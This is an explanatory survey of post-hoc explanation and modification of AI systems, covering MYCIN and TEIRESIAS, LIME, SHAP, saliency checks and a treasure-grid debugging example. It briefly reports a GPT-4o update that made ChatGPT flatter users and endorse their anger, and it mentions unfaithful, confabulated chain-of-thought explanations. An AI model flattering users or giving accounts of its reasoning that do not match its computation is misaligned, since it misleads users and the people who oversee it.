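# Explaining and modifying an AI system's behaviour after the fact: techniques, simple cases and failures

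## What it means to explain and modify a decision after the fact

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how people can find out why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of this work is post-hoc, or after the fact, meaning that someone applies a separate method to a trained system to explain a decision it has usually already made. For instance, an engineer may want to know why a warehouse robot turned left into a shelf. The engineer will also want to modify the robot, which cannot change the original decision but changes what the robot does when the same or a similar situation comes up again.

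The alternative to explaining a system after the fact is to build one that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) calls this kind of explanation intrinsic and reserves "post-hoc" for explanations that come after the learning phase. Developers often accept an opaque network for its performance, as *TREX* (2026) notes, and interpret it afterwards.

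Software can repeat a decision, which helps engineers study it after the fact. If they have kept the trained system and its input, they can run it again with one part altered and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this deliberate change an intervention. Localisation is the search for the part responsible for a behaviour.

### Policies, weights and activations

An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another in an environment. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In a very small game, the policy could be a table with one entry per situation, but in most current systems it is a neural network, and nobody wrote the rule down.

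A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after one more fixed operation. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the inputs 6 and 2 computes 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 1. The weights come from training and stay the same for every later input. The result, 1, is an activation, a number that the network computes from a particular input and that can change when the input does.

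Neither sort of number is labelled, so to find out whether the activations contain some concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one concept from them. They might record a game-playing network's activations in a thousand positions, mark the positions where a treasure lies to the right, and train the probe to distinguish these from the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it when choosing a move. Researchers need an intervention to determine whether it does.

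### Faithful and plausible explanations

If a bank's model refuses a loan and an explanation method gives low income as the reason, most readers would find the explanation convincing. But if the model in fact relied on the applicant's postcode, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. An explanation is faithful if it gives what actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds likely. Jacovi and Goldberg set out this distinction in 2020. It matters even more for language models, because they can write fluent accounts of their own behaviour. A fluent explanation that contains false claims is called a confabulation. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, may not match the computation behind the answer.

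Faithfulness is difficult to check because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the loan case, an observer who has read "postcode" should expect the outcome to change with a new address but not with a pay rise, and the bank can then test both predictions.

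A test of this kind is useful only if an explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition, and cites earlier findings about methods whose explanations stayed the same after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Such explanations cannot depend on anything the model learned. The same paper treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but the degrees are hard to compare because existing criteria disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tries to formalise this problem. Because of this disagreement, it helps to know which test a "faithful" explanation passed.

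Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as this refusal. A global explanation describes the whole policy, meaning how the model treats applicants in general. For agents, Saulières adds an intermediate scope, a particular sequence of actions. An engineer may learn little about the next case from a local explanation, even a correct one, which is a serious limitation for anyone who intends to change the system.

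### Where people can make a change

There are four places to intervene, and they differ mainly in how long the change lasts and how easily people can take it back.

| Place | What people alter | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context | The text or other input that the model receives | While the text stays in the input | Delete the text |
| Activations | Numbers inside the network while it runs | While the extra code runs | Switch the code off |
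| Weights | The stored numbers themselves | Until later training overwrites it | Restore a saved copy |
| Training data or reward | What training teaches | Through every later model that learns from the corrected data or reward | Restore the old data or reward and train again |

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the first three. Instructions require few resources, but their effect can vary with small differences in wording. Steering means changing activations while the model runs. In a simple version, researchers record the activations for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set from the other, and add the difference to the model's activations while it writes. This difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a direction that represents one recognisable concept is called a feature. Researchers can make finer changes by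 targeting features found by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many features) or circuits (connected parts that carry out one computation). Because a network often stores several concepts in overlapping form, steering one may disturb others.

Developers can change a model's weights by fine-tuning or by weight editing. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, and it can erode abilities that the examples do not cover. Weight editing changes selected weights directly, by calculation, to alter one stored association or behaviour. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activations to rigid weights. Weights are rigid only in a relative sense, because a developer who has kept the old ones can restore them.

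OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 after an update had made it flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old model also removes any real improvements made by the update.

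To explain a behaviour, a developer might trace it back to the reward used in training. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". It then compared outputs from training and found that the reward for this personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so for that model the company added an instruction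 against goblins to its coding tool Codex, and published a command that lets users remove it.

### Testing a change

A change should, at a minimum, work on the case that prompted it. Suppose a company has a new director and an engineer edits a language model's weights to reflect this. The model should now give the new name when a user asks who runs the company. It should also give that name when the user asks who the boss is, or writes in another style. This is generality, the degree to which a change takes effect in other cases where it should. The model's answers about the directors of other companies should stay the same. This is specificity, the degree to which a change leaves everything else alone. Research on weight editing measures these three properties as efficacy, paraphrase success and neighbourhood success.

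Researchers have often not examined whether a change lasts. Developers usually keep modifying a model, and the next round of fine-tuning may undo the repair. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several older open models and then fine-tuned the models on other material, mostly commonsense questions. In one configuration, with 1,000 edits to Llama 2, the edits' success rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and to 24.36% after fine-tuning of all weights. Results varied considerably, and with a different editing method on another model, GPT-J, the success rate barely fell after full fine-tuning, from 99.10% to 98.74%.

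*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests one possible reason for the decay. Original training presents an ordinary fact in many phrasings and probably spreads it over many layers, whereas an edit typically relies on a single phrasing or changes only certain layers. Decay can help by removing an attacker's edit, but it also means that someone has to retest a correction after every later round of training.

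### A worked example: the treasure grid

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a small test world for a planned benchmark of explanation methods. An agent moves on a six-by-six grid, where a large treasure gives a reward of 10, a small one 1, and a pit −5. One fault they propose to plant in the agent is "mild myopia", a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count during training. The closer it is to 0, the more the agent is trained to favour immediate rewards over later ones.

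Two simplifications make the case easy to calculate. The episode ends at the first treasure, and a treasure *d* steps away has the value

value = reward × (discount factor)^*d*.

(The standard formula, as in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), uses a power one lower. This changes both treasures by the same factor and leaves their order intact.)

An agent stands in a row with a small treasure (worth 1) one step to its left and a large one (worth 10) four steps to its right. We observe it go left and collect the small treasure. With a discount factor of 0.3, the small treasure has a value of 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the large one 10 × 0.3⁴ = 0.081. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values would be 0.99 and 9.61, and the agent would go right.

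To explain the agent's choice, a developer who does not yet know about the 0.3 discount factor might use a common tool called a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that influenced an action. Here it may well highlight the small treasure. "It was looking at the small treasure" would then be true, but a working agent also has to register the small treasure in order to reject it, so the statement does not distinguish a working agent from a broken one. It also does not distinguish one fault from another. Suppose the discount factor were correct and the training code had instead clipped every reward to at most 1, another fault on the list. The values would be 0.99 for the small treasure and 0.96 for the large one, and the agent would still go left. Rachum and colleagues expect some explanation methods to do harm in this way, by confidently reporting a symptom that is true but is not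 the cause. They have not yet tested this prediction.

It would be more useful to know what the agent expects and when. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) breaks the value of an action down into the outcomes expected at each future time step. For the myopic agent, this should show a reward of 1 after one step on the left and a reward of 10 after four steps on the right. If the agent expects the larger reward and still goes left, that suggests it heavily discounts delayed rewards. If the rewards had been clipped, the agent would have learned to expect a reward of only 1 on the right.

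**Localising.** The developer can check this with an intervention that starts the agent one square further to the right, so that the small treasure is two steps away and the large one three. The myopic agent now compares 0.09 with 0.27 and goes for the large treasure, while an agent with clipped rewards compares 0.98 with 0.97 and still goes for the small one. If the agent goes right, the developer can rule out clipping and has good reason to look up the discount factor in the training code. The result also supports the global explanation that this agent takes the large treasure only if it lies at most one step further away than the small one.

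A quick way to change the decision would be to add a rule that overrides the network and forces the first move to the right. This works in the original layout because the forced step puts the agent on the square from the previous test, where the large treasure is worth more even with a discount factor of 0.3. The slower fix is to set the discount factor to 0.99 and retrain.

**Checking.** The two repairs look identical until the layout changes.

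| Layout | Faulty agent (0.3) | Faulty agent with forced first move right | Retrained agent (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 step left, large 4 steps right | Small | Large | Large |
| Small 1 step right, large 4 steps left | Small | Small | Large |
| Small 1 step right, large 2 steps left | Large | Small | Large |

In the second layout the patch lacks generality, because the forced move puts the agent onto the small treasure. The third is arguably worse, because the faulty agent handled it correctly (0.9 against 0.3) and the patch breaks it, which is a failure of specificity. A patch can succeed on the original case without a correct explanation behind it. Ostermann and colleagues similarly warn that changing a model's behaviour by steering does not prove that anyone has understood its reasoning.

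With a discount factor of 0.99, the large treasure keeps the higher value until it is 230 steps further away than the small one. No two squares of the grid are more than ten steps apart if the agent moves along rows and columns, so the retrained agent should choose correctly wherever it has a clear path, provided that training succeeds and includes varied layouts. An agent trained only on the first layout could learn just to go right, and would then fail much as the patched one does. The corrected value is in the training code, so the next agent trained with that code will have it too. If the developer had adjusted only this agent's weights, the next training run would bring the fault back.

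## Expert systems that explained their rules and accepted corrections (1970s and 1980s)

An expert system is a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, an influential early example, in 1972. It advised doctors on serious infections, at first of the blood and later also meningitis. It asked about the patient, listed the bacteria likely to be responsible and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and later about 500, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a retrospective by the project's researchers. They kept these rules separate from the inference engine, the general program that applied them.

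### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from a question, such as which organism had caused the infection, and worked back to the facts. UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* reduces the procedure to a few lines of pseudocode. To establish a goal, the program first checks whether it already has the answer. If not, it looks for a rule whose "then" part concludes something about the goal, and treats each condition in the "if" part as a new goal. If there is no such rule, it asks the user. The pseudocode leaves out uncertainty, whereas MYCIN tried every relevant rule because several rules could add evidence for or against the same conclusion.

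*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN's goal is to identify a bacterium from a blood culture. Rule 003 can help but needs the bacterium's category, so finding the category becomes a goal too. Rule 037 gives strong evidence that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN has already established the first three conditions. It has no rule for determining the fourth, so it asks the doctor.

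The doctor could type WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question. MYCIN then printed Rule 037 in English, listing the three established conditions separately from the one still open. A second WHY moved up a level, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moved down a level, so when the doctor asked about the oxygen condition, MYCIN cited Rule 027. For the dye test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

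MYCIN took these answers from a record of the consultation called the history tree. For each goal, the tree listed the rules that MYCIN had tried and, if a rule had failed, which condition had caused the failure, so doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion. Translating the rules into English took little extra work because the programmers had built them all from about 60 basic functions and given each function a template.

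### Correcting MYCIN with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis wrote the program TEIRESIAS so that medical experts could correct MYCIN without knowing how to program. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a session from December 1975. MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing.

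TEIRESIAS began with the wrong entry and displayed the rule behind it, Rule 184. This rule gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and if its category is unknown. The expert accepted the rule but said the category should not have been unknown, because MYCIN should have concluded that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have led to this conclusion and marked the condition that had kept each from applying. The expert considered both rules correct and agreed that neither should have applied to this patient, which meant that a rule was missing.

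The expert typed in a new rule, Rule 383: if the infection was a primary bacteremia (a type of blood infection) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there was strong evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS translated this mainly by spotting keywords, and its first attempt turned two conditions into four. The expert edited the result until TEIRESIAS printed back a correct English version.

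TEIRESIAS next compared the rule with a rule model, a statistical summary of existing rules on the same topic. The model covered six rules, and those that mentioned the infection and the site of the culture usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS therefore offered to add this condition, and took the value, the gastrointestinal tract, from the patient's record. The expert agreed and typed a reason for the new rule, which TEIRESIAS stored with the author's name, the date and the case. It then reran the consultation with the saved answers, and MYCIN listed *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. Now that MYCIN could infer the category, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that needed the category added the two missing bacteria.

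One new rule removed three errors, but Davis had planted the fault by deleting a rule and every reference to it. The stored record lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of Rule 383, so he seems to have played the expert as well. The session demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show how often doctors could repair faults that nobody had planted.

The check against the rule model could also make a correction too narrow. The extra condition was certain to hold for this patient because its value came from the patient's record, but Davis acknowledges that the right condition may be more general. Rule 383 would not apply to a similar patient whose infection had entered the body by another route. Davis also warns that rule models are useful only if the existing rules are correct and resemble the rules added later.

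### A worked example with certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expressed how strongly the rule supported its conclusion. A value of 1 meant that the conclusion was definitely true, and −1 that it was definitely false. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainty factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

combined certainty = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

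The second rule closes a fraction *b* of the gap between *a* and full certainty. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

Suppose that two rules support *E. coli* as a possible cause of a patient's meningitis, with certainty factors of 0.4 and 0.3, and that all their conditions definitely hold. Together they give 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. One rule supports *Klebsiella* with a factor of 0.5, so *E. coli* is ahead. A doctor who doubts this types HOW, reads the two rules and sees that the 0.4 rule is faulty. When the doctor withdraws it, *E. coli* drops to 0.3 and *Klebsiella* leads. Lowering the faulty rule's certainty factor to 0.28 would also have put *Klebsiella* ahead, since 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.72 is just under 0.5.

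Withdrawing the same rule can leave another patient's diagnosis unchanged. If a third rule with a certainty factor of 0.4 also applied, *E. coli* would fall from about 0.75 to 0.58 and still rank first. MYCIN kept a group of leading hypotheses, so it did not depend on picking a single one. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that certainty factors might have been unreliable for choosing the best diagnosis.

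The rule that the doctor reads is a translation of the code that MYCIN runs, so a doctor who finds a faulty sentence in the explanation has also found the rule to change. Withdrawing that rule must remove its 0.4 from every later calculation. In the treasure grid, by contrast, a saliency map could be accurate and still leave the developer searching for the cause.

The inference engine was an exception. MYCIN had no way to translate the engine's code, so the programmers wrote separate explanation routines based on their own understanding of how it worked, as Scott and colleagues describe. TEIRESIAS was built on the assumption that the engine was sound. Experts who disagreed with a result but found no wrong step could report this only as a last resort.

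### What the rules left out

William Clancey found a different weakness when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print this rule but not the reason for it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains that the drug accumulates in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, for instance when the infection might kill the child.

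Clancey reports that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. They had not deliberately withheld such reasons. The intermediate steps are generally the same from patient to patient, so the rules did not need to include them as conditions.

MYCIN's strategy was also hidden in its rules. One rule applied if the patient had meningitis, only circumstantial evidence was available, the meningitis was bacterial, the patient was over 17 and the patient was an alcoholic. Only the last condition was evidence for particular bacteria. The first three set the context and influenced the order in which MYCIN pursued its goals, and the age condition stopped it from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. All five looked alike in the rule, so an expert might delete the age condition as medically irrelevant without realising what it did. MYCIN also tried the rules for a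 goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. This was often why it asked one question before another, but the WHY command did not show this.

Clancey argues that an explanation can be faithful and still not tell people enough to make a good change. His example is a rule containing a table that relates the level of protein in the spinal fluid to four types of meningitis. A physician new to MYCIN could read every number in the table, but would need to know why it was correct before changing one.

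Clancey reorganised the rules into NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately from the medical associations, after many hours of consultation with the original authors. He also wrote a program that explained 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules by relating them to the steps of an infection, such as an organism entering the body and travelling to the brain's lining. MYCIN did not use these steps to reach its diagnosis. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes justifications of this kind as post-hoc design rationales, which do not prove that a rule is correct but help people understand why someone wrote it and improve it later.

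### Rules that interact, and the cost of writing them

Rule 383 shows how a correction can affect cases other than the one that prompted it. Rule 184 supports *Pseudomonas* only while the category is unknown, so any new rule that establishes the category can disable Rule 184. If a later patient meets the conditions of Rule 383 but has a *Pseudomonas* infection, the correction removes evidence for the right answer. Rerunning the first patient's consultation cannot reveal this problem. Davis only briefly considered how a new rule would affect the others, and noted that it was difficult even to define when two uncertain rules contradict each other.

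Some errors came from the arithmetic that combined the rules. In MYCIN's original version, eight or nine supporting rules could raise the certainty factor of a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199. MYCIN generally treated values of 0.2 or less as too weak to use, so one opposing rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. An expert checking the rules one at a time might have found nothing wrong. The researchers changed the formula for conflicting evidence in about 1977, and the same rules then gave about 0.99.

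A related problem was that the formula for positive evidence let many weak rules add up to near certainty. For example, ten rules of 0.1 each together give 0.65. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this never became serious for infectious diseases but that some other fields would need a different formula. Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks, which are based on probability theory, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

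Davis estimated that assembling a knowledge base by hand could take several person-years. TEIRESIAS accepted one rule at a time, which suited a nearly complete system but was less useful when whole areas of the subject were still missing. It also required experts who could put their knowledge into words. Davis did not consider the approach suitable for the parts of speech understanding or scene recognition that depend on low-level signal processing.

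Neural networks can learn such tasks from examples, without anyone stating the rules. Developers who adopted them gave up a system in which a doctor could read the step that led to a wrong diagnosis, dispute it and replace it in the same session. A network's weight has no author or recorded reason, and it does not normally correspond to a single medical claim that an expert could withdraw. Researchers can extract readable rules from a trained network, but correcting those rules does not change its decisions unless the rules replace the network.

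## Explaining a learned model from the outside (from 2016)

A trained neural network has no written rules to print, as MYCIN had, so many of the explanation methods that became popular after 2016 rely on running it on altered inputs. They describe a decision in terms of the input, such as the words in a message or an applicant's income, without examining the network's internals. They do not identify a part of the network to edit, so someone who wants to change the model needs a description they can use to predict what a change would do.

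### A simple model fitted around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input, and LIME tries to describe that neighbourhood. To explain how a classifier labelled a message, it makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, in which every word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies that resemble the original count more heavily. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

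L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the classifier, π the weighting by resemblance, L the weighted error of *g* in imitating *f*, and Ω a penalty for complexity. In most of their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues limited an explanation to ten words.

One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

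In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. LIME can handle snow because it fills a region of the picture that the method can grey out. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME could not explain in this way why a classifier labels sepia-toned photos "retro", since the tone does not belong to any one region.

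They also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten known words per text, and it found over 90% of those words. But LIME deletes words at random, so two runs can explain the same decision differently. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

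### Dividing the credit among inputs

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 60. The score is 10 with no inputs, 30 with income alone, and 20 with postcode alone. Income and postcode together therefore add 50 points, but it isn't obvious how to divide these between them, because each input adds more when the other is present.

Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in game theory in 1953, when he showed how to divide a sum that players earn together. His method adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

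| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Postcode first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two shares add up to 50, as they should. Suppose the bank lends at a score of 35 or more and wants to stop using postcodes. A manager who subtracts the postcode's share of 20 from 60 expects a score of 40, which is enough for a loan. But the model's score without the postcode is 30, so the bank would refuse the applicant.

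This happens because 20 of the 50 points arise only when both inputs are present. The Shapley value gives each input half of those points, but removing either input loses all 20. An input's share of the credit therefore does not predict the effect of changing that input. The removal test, in turn, does not predict what would happen if a bank retrained the model without postcodes, because the new model might rely more on income or on something else that varies with the neighbourhood.

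For *M* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v* is the score that the set produces. With two inputs, both weights are ½, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into an explanation method called SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction into a sum of shares with three properties. The shares, together with a base value, must add up to the model's output. A missing input must get a share of zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its share must not fall. The proof doesn't show that a sum describes a model well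 when its inputs interact as strongly as income and postcode do here.

SHAP also has to estimate these values. The number of combinations doubles with every additional input and exceeds a million at 20. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the output over other values the input could have had. To make this practical, Lundberg and Lee often assume that inputs are independent. In the bank's case, the average would then include high incomes in postcodes where hardly anyone earns that much, and the model may behave oddly on such unlikely applicants.

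### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

A refused applicant may care less about shares of credit than about what would have led to a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed answering this directly in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "With an income €5,000 higher, you would have received the loan." To find one, a program searches for an altered input *x*′ that minimises

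λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is the desired output, *d* measures the distance from the real input *x*, and λ sets how strictly the output must match.

Unlike a Shapley value, such a statement predicts the model's output on an altered input, so anyone with access to the model can check it. But there are usually several counterfactuals. If moving to another district would also have produced the loan, the choice between the two depends on how *d* compares a change of address with €5,000, which the model does not determine. The search may also return an impossible change, such as becoming younger. Even a sensible counterfactual holds only for this applicant and this version of the model.

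Finding a counterfactual can require changing several inputs at once. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a procedure that removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed. The procedure did poorly at finding the words that decision trees relied on, because removing a single word often did not change a tree's prediction.

### Explainers that disagree

Explanation methods can disagree even on the bank's four scores. If we fit a linear model to the scores, as LIME does, but weight all four equally, income gets 30 and postcode 20, the same as their Shapley values. LIME normally gives less weight to cases that are further from the real applicant. If the case with no inputs gets almost no weight, income gets about 40 and postcode about 30, which are the effects of removing each one. Both results are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Lundberg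 and Lee show that LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, and derive weights that do.

Krishna and colleagues studied how often this happens in practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They compared six common methods on tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them, or whether they raised or lowered the output. They also interviewed data scientists, who had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and often relied on the method they preferred. In the bank's case, a manager who plans to drop the postcode should rerun the model without it, whichever explanation looks more convincing.

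### Maps of the pixels that mattered

Explanations for images are often saliency maps. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so any change to the weights changes the map. In deep networks these maps tend to look noisy. A variant called guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network.

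Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time starting nearest the output, and compared the maps after each step with the originals. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method based on one of the later layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, did not change, however much of the network was random.

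Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. In a network trained on randomly labelled handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. A person would probably have found the resulting map reasonable. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures.

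The results for integrated gradients, another popular method, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of the network. But the method also gives each pixel a sign, which shows whether it counts for or against the answer. When the comparison included these signs, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately.

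Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had influenced the outcome. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map highlights the digit, but a map from an untrained network may do so too. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the input was two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photos for the untrained one.

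This weakens the case against guided backpropagation in general. It helps less with debugging a classifier of ordinary photos, where the map can still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good methods from mediocre ones. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps for its image classifier change considerably when the classifier's weights are randomized.

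### The case for models that need no explainer

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. A simpler explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected cannot know whether their case is one of them. She also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate. For data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous offences, she reported that short lists of rules often do about as well. In one of her examples, a few rules predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

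The developers of explanation methods accept part of this. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They reply that it only needs to be right for cases close to the one being explained. That is enough for a user who wants to know about a single loan decision, if someone has checked how well the simple model used as the explanation fits near that case.

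Others reply that a readable model can still be hard to understand. A linear model with thousands of inputs has visible weights, but nobody can take them all in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the inner workings of a small model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its serious mistakes. Similarly, doctors could read Clancey's tetracycline rule without learning the reason for it.

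Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data, where developers can train both kinds of model and compare them. If a bank finds that a short list of rules is as accurate as its network, it has little reason to keep the network, and it can correct a rule directly. It is much harder to find a short list of rules that recognises objects in photos or plays a video game from the pixels on the screen. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but most developers of image classifiers still use opaque networks.

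### Explaining what an agent does

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted saliency maps to agents that play Atari games. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. This produced clearer maps than using gradients. Their agents had one output that chose the action and another that estimated future reward, so they drew a map for each output in a different colour. They also made videos of agents that played badly, to find out what those agents based their decisions on.

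If a saliency map is bright around a gap in the wall in Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a viewer may say that the agent is aiming for the gap. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about an altered game. In Breakout, one could move the gap and see whether the bright patch and the agent's behaviour followed it. After testing three types of saliency map this way, they concluded that the maps are better suited to exploring than to explaining. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, likewise recommends using the maps to generate hypotheses, then testing these by other means.

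A map also covers only one moment. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan and Ofra Amir published in 2018, condenses many hours of play into a few short clips. It ranks moments by the difference between the agent's estimates for its best and worst available actions. A large difference means the agent estimates that a mistake there would lead to a much worse result.

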